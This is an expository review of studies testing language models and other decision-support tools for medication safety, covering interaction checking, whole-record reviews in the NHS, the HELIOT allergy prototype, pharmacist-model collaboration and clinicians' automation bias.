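Outlier detectors and ranking models mostly use the same coded data as hand-written rules. A language model can also read the free text in a record, and it can comment on any drug without a separate rule for that drug. Researchers have mainly tested language models on checking lists of drugs for interactions and on reviewing patients' full records. Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are more capable, so the kinds of mistakes found will probably stay relevant for longer than the scores.

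### What a model can read that a lookup cannot

A lookup cannot use the clinic note recording that the invented patient has stopped taking spironolactone. Suppose the record also contains a discharge summary from last year that mentions a full course of cephalexin with no reaction. The allergy check could not use that either. A doctor who had read both notes could reasonably dismiss the potassium and cefazolin alerts.

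Goals of care are often recorded in free text too. For example, a frail patient may have agreed with a doctor to stop drugs that only prevent future illness. The coded record then shows that the prescriptions ended, but not why.

A language model could supply such facts to an ordinary decision tree. In the earlier notation, *x* stood for the facts that the tree reads, and the model would add to them:

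*x* = (coded facts, *M*(notes))

Here the language model, *M*, answers narrow questions, such as whether the patient still takes spironolactone, and hand-written rules determine what to display. A pharmacist can check each answer against the note it came from.

The alternative is to give the model the whole record and ask it to list any problems. This can find problems that no rule covers, but it is much harder to test because there is no fixed set of questions with known answers.

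Clinical notes can be wrong. Doctors sometimes copy an old note into a new one, so a drug the patient stopped months ago can still appear current. A model that reads more text also has more contradictions to resolve.

### Connecting a model to a drug database

A model can answer drug questions from what it learned in training, but those answers are sometimes wrong. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested a model that had no drug reference to consult. In reviews of three patients, it misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, in a different way each time: as containing the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, as a calcium channel blocker, and as an opioid. A drug database would have supplied the correct ingredient.

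Software can give a language model facts about a drug product by looking up the product's code in a database and adding the matching entry to the model's prompt. The result is exact, but it covers only what an editor has put in the database.

The other common method is retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, which searches a collection of documents. For the potassium order, it would work roughly like this:

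1. Software turns the order into a search, such as "potassium chloride with spironolactone".
2. It finds the passages that match best, perhaps from the drug's labeling and a review article.
3. It adds these passages to the prompt, along with the patient's record.
4. The model writes an answer based on all of this text.

Retrieval can help with questions that no database field covers, such as how quickly a patient's potassium is likely to rise. But the search may return an irrelevant passage, and even when it finds the right one, the model may misread it.

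Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested five models on invented cases with and without retrieval. Retrieval helped every model except the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which identified 51% of the prescribing errors without it and 49% with it. The researchers suggest that the retrieved text was sometimes irrelevant or conflicted with what the model had already learned. They also note that they used few cases, and a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance.

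OpenEvidence is a retrieval tool that answers doctors' questions with citations to the medical literature. Its developer claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 standardized prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the cited papers supported the answers.

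Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin found mistakes in OpenEvidence's dosing advice for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose, according to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). Asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarized research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post by Wisconsin health librarians, adds that earlier research had largely overlooked errors in how the tool summarizes its sources.

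The two studies are compatible because a tool can cite a real paper and still apply it to the wrong patients or report the wrong dose from it. These individual errors don't show how often the tool is wrong, but they are a good reason to check a dose in a drug database before using it.

### Models as interaction checkers

ClinicalKey AI is Elsevier's retrieval tool, which draws on the publisher's own medical literature. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared it with LexiDrug, the current name for Lexicomp, on 280 drug pairs. The two agreed on the mechanism of the interaction for more than 99% of pairs. This high agreement is less impressive because there were only two main categories: one drug changes how the body handles the other, or their effects combine.

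They agreed much less on what a prescriber should do:

| | ClinicalKey AI | LexiDrug |
|---|---|---|
| Advises avoiding the combination | 174 pairs | 110 pairs |
| Advises modifying the treatment | 32 pairs | 108 pairs |
| Rates the evidence as high | 85% | 23.5% |
| States how soon the interaction begins | 276 pairs | 193 pairs |
| Lists risk factors | 278 pairs | 200 pairs |
| Names alternative drugs | 278 pairs | 150 pairs |

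If a hospital interrupted prescribers whenever the advice was to avoid a drug pair, switching from LexiDrug to ClinicalKey AI would cause 58% more pairs to trigger an interruption. The researchers warn that the resulting burden could be unsustainable.

The disagreement was greatest for tyrosine kinase inhibitors taken with proton pump inhibitors, which suppress stomach acid. ClinicalKey AI often advised avoiding the combination entirely. Following that advice could leave a cancer patient with untreated stomach symptoms or on a less effective cancer drug.

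The high evidence ratings are probably a side effect of retrieval. The researchers suggest that the tool rates an article in a reputable journal as strong evidence even if the article describes only a few cases. A prescriber who saw "avoid" and "high evidence" together would have little reason to suspect that the warning was based on a case report.

The extra detail could still be useful, given how much Malone found missing from standard references. However, the prompt asked for each item, and the researchers checked only whether the tool named an alternative drug, not whether that drug was suitable. All 280 pairs were recognized interactions, so the study could not measure how often the tool warns about harmless pairs.

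An intensive care study tested this more directly. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, used the September 2025 version of the model at a Turkish teaching hospital. They gave it the drug lists of 101 patients and asked only for major or contraindicated interactions. ChatGPT-5 reported an average of 7.2 per patient, compared with 1.1 from UpToDate's interaction checker. Its 726 alerts corresponded to these UpToDate ratings:

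| UpToDate rating | ChatGPT-5 alerts |
|---|---|
| Avoid the combination | 21 |
| Consider changing the treatment | 59 |
| Monitor | 262 |
| No action needed | 35 |
| No interaction listed | 349 |

Only 80 of ChatGPT-5's 726 alerts (11%) concerned pairs in UpToDate's top two categories, and almost half concerned pairs for which UpToDate listed no interaction. ChatGPT-5 gave many more warnings than UpToDate but was not a complete substitute for it, because it missed 25 interactions for which UpToDate advises considering a change of treatment.

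Some of the 349 extra alerts may reflect the study's method. The researchers did not count deliberate combinations, such as two blood pressure drugs, as interactions, but the model's prompt did not mention this exception.

The study's headline sensitivity of 69.8% and specificity of 52.4% measure whether the two systems agreed on which of the top two severity labels to give a patient, not how many interactions ChatGPT-5 found. Ceylan and colleagues also seem to have swapped these figures with the predictive values, since their published counts give a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 36.7%. The counts of individual alerts are more informative.

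Earlier and smaller models had trouble even finding the right pair. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hid one interacting pair in each list of four to six drugs. Three models, including GPT-4o-mini, found it in about 69% to 80% of lists, and their answers varied between runs. The researchers note that conventional software finds every pair in its database. For this narrow task, a language model can at best match a faster, cheaper database lookup.

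### Why agreement with a database is a poor measure

These studies treat a database as the standard, but the database may itself be giving too many alerts. Of the 647 alerts that pharmacists rated at Erlangen, only 105 were useful. Suppose one model reproduced all 647 alerts and another showed only the 105 useful ones:

| | Reproduces every alert | Shows only useful alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 647 | 105 |
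| Sensitivity, with the database as the standard | 100% | 16.2% |
| Positive predictive value, with the pharmacists as the standard | 16.2% | 100% |

The second model would score very poorly on agreement with the database, although it is the one a hospital would want. The same measure would count a missed interaction against a model that correctly gave no warning about potassium chloride for the invented patient.

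The result also depends on which database the researchers choose. In the anticoagulant comparison, a model that copied Micromedex perfectly would appear to exaggerate at least 48 of the 107 shared pairs if judged against Lexicomp.

ChatGPT-5's disagreement with UpToDate is not evidence of good judgment, because the model received only drug names and could not have tailored its alerts to the patients. Some of the 349 alerts that UpToDate did not support might identify real risks, but experts would have to review each alert with the patient's record to find them.

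### The NHS study of whole-patient reviews

Exam-style tests have given mixed impressions of how well models review prescriptions. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian et al., 2025) tested leading models on questions from pharmacy textbooks and found that they matched or beat licensed pharmacists on some tasks. The pharmacists could not use the references they would normally consult.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote simulated consultations for *RxSafeBench* and asked models to choose among three drugs, one of which treated the patient's symptoms but was unsafe because of a contraindication or interaction. On the interaction cases, GPT-4 was right only 30% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 38%. Models did particularly badly when the consultation implied the risk without stating it. Most of these models were already old by the end of 2025,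 and neither test used real patients' records.

Normand and colleagues used real records from the National Health Service (NHS) in Cheshire and Merseyside, in northwest England. They tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download and run. For each patient, the model received a chronological list of coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital visits, and had to identify any problem that needed action and propose what to do.

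The researchers selected 300 patients. A third had a problem that a simple database query could find, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller prescribed to someone with a peptic ulcer. Another third were similarly complex but had no such problem. The rest came from the wider population of patients without such a problem, and the model had flagged half of them. The researchers excluded 23 patients, mostly because of poor data, leaving 277.

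An experienced clinician reviewed each patient's record and the model's output, and judged that 206 patients had a problem needing action:

| Patients with a problem | Number | Share of 206 |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged at least one problem | 206 | 100% |
| Model also identified every problem correctly | 121 | 58.7% |
| Model also proposed the right action | 71 | 34.5% |

The model correctly left alone 59 of the 71 patients without a problem, a specificity of 83.1%. Adding these 59 to the 71 fully correct reviews gives 130 of 277, or 46.9%.

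The 46.9% is not an estimate for ordinary patients, because the researchers deliberately included many complex ones. They estimate that 41.5% of the general adult population has a problem by the clinician's standard, and that the model's specificity there is 92.3%. If it gave fully correct reviews for 34.5% of people with a problem, the overall share would be

0.415 × 0.345 + 0.585 × 0.923 = 0.68

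or about 68%. Most of that would come from correctly leaving people alone. For the patients who need help, the model would still usually get some part of the answer wrong.

The model also did worse for patients taking more drugs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score based on the clinician's ratings was 0.83 for patients taking up to four drugs and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. A reliable review would be most useful for patients on many drugs.

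Simple queries caught some problems that the model missed. In 52 patients, the clinician confirmed the problem that a query had found. The model flagged all 52 patients but did not name that problem in nine of them. The clinician disagreed with about 30% of the queries' findings, but the nine missed problems are a good reason to run rules alongside a model.

### Errors of fact and errors of context

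Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five types:

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on too little information | 51 | Pausing methotrexate without consulting the specialist who prescribed it |
| Applying a guideline that doesn't suit the patient | 49 | Restarting preventive heart drugs near the end of life |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths as a duplicate |
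| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Listing the wrong ingredient for Monomil XL |
| Proposing unsafe steps toward a sensible goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

Of the 178 failures, 153 (86%) were failures of context, in which the model's facts were correct but were applied badly. The other 25 (14%) were errors of fact. A perfect drug database that prevented all 25 would still have left the 153 failures of context.

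One patient was an 80-year-old woman with coronary heart disease, heart failure, kidney disease and severe frailty. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs. The model flagged all four as missing and recommended restarting them. The clinician judged that stopping them was appropriate care near the end of life, though restarting them might have been reasonable for a younger, healthier patient. The record contained no note about her wishes, but the clinician recognized the likely reason using only the coded data that the model also had.

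In another case, a 56-year-old woman took two ramipril tablets for her heart and circulation, one of 2.5 mg and one of 1.25 mg. The model called this a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. She was meant to take 3.75 mg, a dose that no single tablet provides. Following this advice would have cut her dose by a third. An ordinary duplicate check could make the same mistake, but it would only display a warning, not recommend a specific change to her treatment.

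Only one failure seemed likely to cause severe harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. The model recommended that a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation stop taking verapamil immediately. It had found a real problem, since verapamil is unsafe in heart failure. But the drug was probably controlling her heart rate, which could have risen dangerously if she stopped without a replacement. The clinician advised first finding out why she took it and considering a safer alternative.

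Of the other failures, 48.3% would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm, such as an injury that needed further treatment. These ratings are fairly reassuring, but routine reviews of long-term drugs offer fewer chances to cause sudden harm than emergency prescribing does.

Better instructions do not prevent every error. The prompt included guidance that doctors often combine tablet strengths to reach a dose and that very frail patients may not need preventive drugs, but the model still made mistakes on both points.

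Other instructions in the prompt may have made things worse. They required the model to propose specific actions and allowed a referral as an answer only if the model also stated what needed to happen. This could easily discourage a model from suggesting a call to the rheumatologist before pausing methotrexate. The prompt also gave "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a good intervention for a patient also taking a beta-blocker. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that their push for decisive answers may have contributed to the model's overconfidence.

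Newer models will probably make fewer of these errors. In an automated comparison on the same patients, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459 out of 1 and a smaller version scored 0.334. MedGemma, which is about the same size as the smaller version but has extra medical training, scored only 0.239, so general ability seems to have mattered more than medical specialization. A more capable model might well recognize that two ramipril tablets add up to an intended dose.

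Language models can also fail when the record is incomplete. One patient with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her record because a hospital supplied it, and the model recommended starting insulin urgently. A better model could infer that she must already be receiving it, but no model could determine her current dose from that record. The safe response is to ask for the missing information, but the study's setup gave the model no way to do so.

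### How much the NHS results can support

The most serious weakness is that a single clinician saw the model's answers before judging what was correct. People who see a proposed answer first tend to shift their own judgment toward it, an effect known as anchoring. The clinician may therefore have overlooked the same problems that the model missed, so the perfect sensitivity may be too high.

The researchers estimated the size of this effect by running the model ten times on each patient. When the model flagged a patient the first time, it flagged the same patient again in 96.4% of repeat runs. At that rate, a second run would have missed about seven of the 206 patients with a problem. When the model did not flag a patient the first time, it left the patient unflagged in only 62.9% of repeat runs. Applying these rates to the clinician's verdicts gives an expected agreement of 87.8% on whether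 a patient needed action. The observed agreement was 95.7%, so the clinician agreed with the output on the screen more often than the model's consistency could explain.

The details of the reviews varied even more. An automated scorer rated each run from 0 to 1 against the clinician's findings, and a typical patient's best and worst scores differed by about 0.55. Only 27 of 190 patients got nearly the same score on every run. The scoring method varied much less, so most of the variation came from the model. With this model, unlike a lookup, a patient's advice could depend on which run the pharmacist saw.

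The lack of free-text notes was another limitation, because the ability to read them is one of the main advantages of a language model. Notes could have explained why a patient stopped a drug or who supplied the insulin. The results may therefore underestimate how well a model would do with a complete record.

Workload would be a problem even if the model were accurate. The model flagged 46.3% of people in the wider population sample, and at that rate it would flag almost a million of the region's 2.1 million adults. The clinician agreed with the flag for 46 of the 51 flagged patients reviewed from this group, so most of these flags were correct by the study's standard. No health service could quickly review that many people, so the model would need to rank them by urgency.

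### Reading reaction histories with HELIOT

HELIOT, an Italian prototype, uses the free text that the NHS study lacked. De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis (*HELIOT*, 2025) designed it for allergies and other drug reactions. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software retrieves the drug's active and inactive ingredients, their alternative names, and the patient's earlier notes. A language model uses this information to classify the type of reaction and how the drug relates to the earlier reaction, such as whether it contains the same ingredient or is a related drug that the patient has since tolerated.

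A fixed table then determines the alert from these two classifications. A past life-threatening or immune reaction to a related drug produces an interruptive alert. Nausea or another non-immune reaction produces a notice that doesn't interrupt. If the patient has since tolerated the drug, no alert appears.

This is close to the design in which a model supplies facts and hand-written rules determine the output. For the invented patient, the model could find the cephalexin course in the discharge summary. The designers' definition of tolerance would still determine whether that course should remove a cefazolin alert, since the two drugs have different side chains.

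De Vito and colleagues tested HELIOT on 1,000 synthetic cases with three models. With GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, it gave the right kind of alert in every case, including all 133 life-threatening ones. Gemma 3, a smaller model that can run on a hospital's own computers, also caught all 133 but gave unnecessary alerts in about 30 cases. Each model classified the cases the same way in all five runs. The researchers had set the models to minimize randomness, and choosing from a short list of categories leaves less room for variation than writing a full medication review.

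According to the researchers, HELIOT would reduce interruptive alerts by 50% to 53% compared with a traditional system. With the two larger models, the number fell by 530, from 959 to 429. This matches the number of patients in the dataset who had tolerated the drug (355) or had non-immune reactions (175), so the size of the reduction follows from the mix of cases the researchers chose. A hospital with fewer recorded tolerances would see a smaller reduction.

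The synthetic notes were also easier than real ones because scripts generated them from templates that included the facts needed for the right answer. Real allergy notes often contain only "penicillin" or "rash", and a model cannot recover the missing details.

The researchers tested HELIOT on real Italian notes, but this part of the study could not show whether it misses dangerous reactions, because none of the 162 patients needed an alert and 114 of them had no known allergy. Software that never gave an alert would have scored 100%. HELIOT gave one or two unnecessary alerts, depending on the model, compared with two for a traditional system. The test suggests that the models can handle routine notes in Italian without raising many false alarms.

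All nine healthcare professionals who rated seven example cases preferred HELIOT's alerts to traditional ones. That makes HELIOT worth testing further, but the next test should use real patients with serious past reactions, including some whose notes are vague or contradictory.

### Pharmacists working with a model

In practice a pharmacist would usually check a model's suggestions, so their combined performance matters more than the model's alone. Ong and colleagues compared pharmacists working alone, the model alone, and the two together. They wrote 40 complex cases across 16 medical and surgical specialties, with a median of 13 medication orders per case, and planted 91 errors in them. Six pharmacists in Singapore took part, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet without retrieval.

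Pharmacists found 46% of the errors when working alone and 61% when using the model. The differences among the three ways of working were not statistically significant (P = 0.38), which is unsurprising with six pharmacists whose scores varied widely. The result is compatible with either a useful improvement or none.

The gain from pairing pharmacists with the model was larger for the 29 errors that could cause serious harm. The pairs found 66% of these, compared with 52% for the model alone and about 44% for pharmacists alone.

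Using the model did not greatly increase false alarms. When pharmacists worked alone, 52% of the problems they flagged were real, compared with 57% when they used the model. In an earlier test, only 35% of the problems the model flagged by itself were real, so the pharmacists seem to have filtered out many of its mistakes.

Dosing errors were the exception. Pharmacists identified 52% of them when working alone but only 43% when using the model. The researchers suggest that the model lacked current dosing guidelines and that its wrong answers misled the pharmacists. Most drug databases already include dose limits, so a system could look them up there and use the model for problems that no database covers.

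The study did not include conventional alerts, so it does not show whether a language model adds anything for a pharmacist who already has a good interaction and dose checker. Most hospitals have to decide whether to add a language model to such a checker.

### The Nairobi clinics

The largest test in routine care was in Kenya. Normand and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Korom and colleagues of a "safety net" based on GPT-4o, built into the electronic records of 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. It covered 39,849 visits and compared clinicians who had access to the tool with colleagues who did not:

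| Type of error | Reduction with the tool |
|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% |

The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. Patients' reports of how they felt soon afterward differed only slightly between the groups, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This is stronger evidence of practical benefit than the tests on invented cases, because clinicians used the tool with their own patients. It also suggests a model can be useful without always being right, since the clinician makes the final decision. But after a 13% reduction, about seven in eight treatment errors remain. Treatment errors also include more than prescribing mistakes, so the figure can't be compared directly with the results for drug alerts.

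The setting probably affected the size of the benefit. Busy primary care clinics may have fewer specialists and pharmacists than a large teaching hospital to catch mistakes. The same tool might add much less on a ward where a pharmacist reviews every order, because good existing care could leave little to improve, as in the Zurich potassium trial.

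## Why prescribers accept, reject or over-rely on advice

The Singapore pharmacists may have missed some dosing errors because they believed the model's wrong answers. Prescribers, by contrast, dismiss most ordinary interaction alerts. Both habits can harm patients. Asking prescribers whether they trust a system measures only their attitude, so it is also necessary to check their behavior for warranted reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

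*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers with and without a language model. Physicians who were wrong on their own adopted the model's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and those who were right on their own resisted the model's wrong answer 64.6% of the time.

Let *G* be the number of decisions where the prescriber alone would be wrong and the advice is right, and *L* the number where the reverse is true. If prescribers adopt a share *r* of the correct advice and resist a share *q* of the wrong advice, then

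change in correct decisions = *rG* − (1 − *q*)*L*

Suppose *G* is 20 and *L* is 10. At the measured rates, prescribers gain about 13 correct decisions and lose about 4, for a net gain of 9. Following all the advice would do slightly better, with a net gain of 10. But if *L* is also 20, following all the advice gains nothing, while prescribers at the measured rates would still gain about 6. More trust therefore improves decisions only if the system is accurate enough.

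### What prescribers say they want

For *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 Australian doctors and pharmacists about the 20 interaction alerts that appeared most often at a teaching hospital. Participants wanted alerts to include the patient's drug history, other illnesses and test results. Many worried less about a combination the patient had already taken without trouble. Participants also asked for shorter text, specific advice on monitoring, and alternative drugs. One pharmacist wanted to know how likely harm was, since the word "major" doesn't distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand.

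Specialty also affected how prescribers responded to warnings. One hospital doctor said that anesthetists constantly prescribe anti-nausea drugs that other doctors rarely use, and click past the same warnings almost daily. The doctor wanted to be able to tell the software, "you've shown me this five times, I don't want to see it".

However, silencing an alert for one user also hides it when that user treats higher-risk patients. An anesthetist who turned off a QT warning after five low-risk patients would not see it for a sixth whose QT interval was already long. It would be safer to silence the alert only for the current patient, until a dose or test result changes.

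Jung, Riedmann and colleagues (2012) surveyed 223 physicians at hospitals in four European countries for *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*. The physicians chose from 20 facts that software could use to filter and rank alerts. They put the severity of the possible effect and the patient's clinical status first, followed by the complexity of the case and the patient's risk factors.

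The surveyed physicians rated the user's professional experience very low as a factor, although some of the Australian interviewees thought that junior doctors benefited more from alerts. The format may explain the difference, because the survey asked physicians to rank their top five factors, while interviewees could mention seniority without weighing it against others.

The physicians also gave less weight to the probability of harm than researchers did in an earlier survey, even though this probability largely determines how many alerts are false alarms.

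### Where stated wishes and behavior differ

Jung and colleagues caution that most of their respondents had never used alerts that took context into account, so their answers might not predict their behavior. The outpatient potassium trial supports this caution, because physicians who could see laboratory values were no more likely to heed alerts for high-risk patients.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. An AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and adding an explanation made little difference (85 ml). Neither how useful doctors rated the explanations nor their general attitude to AI predicted whether they followed the explained advice.

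*Doctors vs. Algorithms* also found that attitudes to AI made little difference. In its first experiment, a system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. The second effect is worrying because prescribers may never discover that a label is wrong if it influences how they judge the patient's response.

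What prescribers say is good evidence of what wastes their time. To learn what improves their decisions, researchers have to measure the decisions.

### Prescribing with unreliable alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested for it in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients, and each patient's drug list contained one clear error that put the patient at risk. The software gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the error for three, and missed the error but flagged a safe drug for the other three.

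| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the real error | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student withheld the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal, but incorrect alerts were worse than none. The students had been told that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which was one click away. Interruptions and longer drug lists did not significantly affect automation bias.

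These figures also show how accurate the software would need to be to do more good than harm. If it is correct for a share *c* of patients, students would miss as many errors as they do without it when

8.3*c* + 77.8(1 − *c*) = 49.1

which gives *c* = 0.41. The same calculation for withheld drugs gives 0.96. Software that was right for three-quarters of patients would roughly halve the missed errors, to 26%, but students would withhold a safe drug from 20% of patients instead of 7%.

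This assumes that students would behave the same way however accurate the software was, which is unlikely. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on automation because it was highly accurate, and so were less able to notice its failures.

The design may also exaggerate how often people miss errors just because no alert appears. Whenever the software missed the real error, it also flagged a safe drug, so a student who removed that drug may have thought the problem was solved. Experienced prescribers might also do better than students.

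The students followed most of the false alerts, while hospital prescribers typically override about 80% of interaction alerts. Experience with the software probably explains much of this gap. The students had heard that the alerts were highly accurate and saw only a few, but hospital prescribers have seen many irrelevant ones. If a better system removed the irrelevant alerts, prescribers might start trusting the rest too readily.

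Prescribers might also rely more on the absence of an alert. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* warns that staff can mistake it for confirmation that a prescription is safe. This mistake is more dangerous with outlier detectors and hybrid systems that miss a quarter or more of problems.

### Faulty advice from learned systems

Most experiments with faulty advice from learned systems concern diagnosis rather than prescribing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomized 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians used case descriptions and chest X-rays to judge why patients were in respiratory failure. Some of the models they saw were deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Clinicians'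 accuracy was 73.0% without a model. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points.

Training physicians to question AI does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

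The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors affected only the three flawed cases, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. But every physician had access to the model, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

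| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Intensive care doctors were much better at catching dangerous doses. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Asked whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out, the physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses. Counting requests for a senior opinion raises this to 92%.

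Several features of the study made the unsafe advice easier to reject. The doses were extreme, and the physicians had already chosen their own doses before they saw the recommendation. They also knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively on patients. Asking prescribers to decide first might help in practice, but would take too long for every routine order.

The same physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved this way would stop about 8 unsafe ones and 287 safe ones. Some of this caution may come from unfamiliarity with the system. People can also develop algorithm aversion, which *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes as losing trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than humans.

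The same group of clinicians can over-rely on incorrect advice and reject correct advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted 50% of the incorrect recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones.

### What explanations did and did not correct

In principle, an explanation lets users notice when a system has reasoned badly. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing half of the clinicians heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heatmap for the age-biased model that highlighted bone density instead of the lungs, which should have been a strong clue that the pneumonia prediction was unreliable. Biased models still lowered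 accuracy by 9.1 percentage points when clinicians saw the heatmaps. This was 2.3 points better than without heatmaps, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

Clinicians may not look more at an explanation when the advice is unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the gaze of 19 physicians from the simulated ward. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but not clearly more at the explanations beside them, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues add that physicians did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after an unsafe recommendation. The physicians seem to have recognized the extreme doses from what they already knew.

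Written reasoning has had better results, though not mainly because it exposes errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without a model, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

| Format | Accuracy compared with no model | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
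|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong answers more often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians identify errors therefore holds only in comparison with the list. Part of the advantage came from the model's accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. In an analysis limited to cases where the model's correctness was the same in all formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

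Citations may make wrong advice more persuasive. In the study that measured reliance in both directions, physicians judged whether the model's cited sources supported its answer. When they thought a source did, adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. In the earlier notation, the net gain is 0.77*G* − 0.65*L* with a supporting citation and 0.34*G* − 0.08*L* without one, so citations would help only if *G* were more than about 1.3 times *L*. However, physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that its source supported it, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference.

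To reduce over-reliance, warning prescribers that a particular recommendation may be wrong looks more promising than giving them an argument for it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged across three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and the traffic light would give false reassurance if all the models made the same mistake.

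### Reasons that a prescriber can check

A reason can be easy to check without describing how the system works, and an accurate description of the system can be useless to a busy prescriber. Four common kinds of reason differ on both points:

| Reason | Can a prescriber check it in seconds? | Does it show how the system produced the output? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule and its source | Yes for the rule, but reading the source takes longer | Yes, if the software actually applied that rule |
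| The patient data that triggered the alert | Yes, by comparing the value and date with the record | Partly, because it shows the inputs but not how the system used them |
| A model's feature weights | Rarely | Partly, and often only approximately |
| A written rationale | Only its individual facts | Not reliably |

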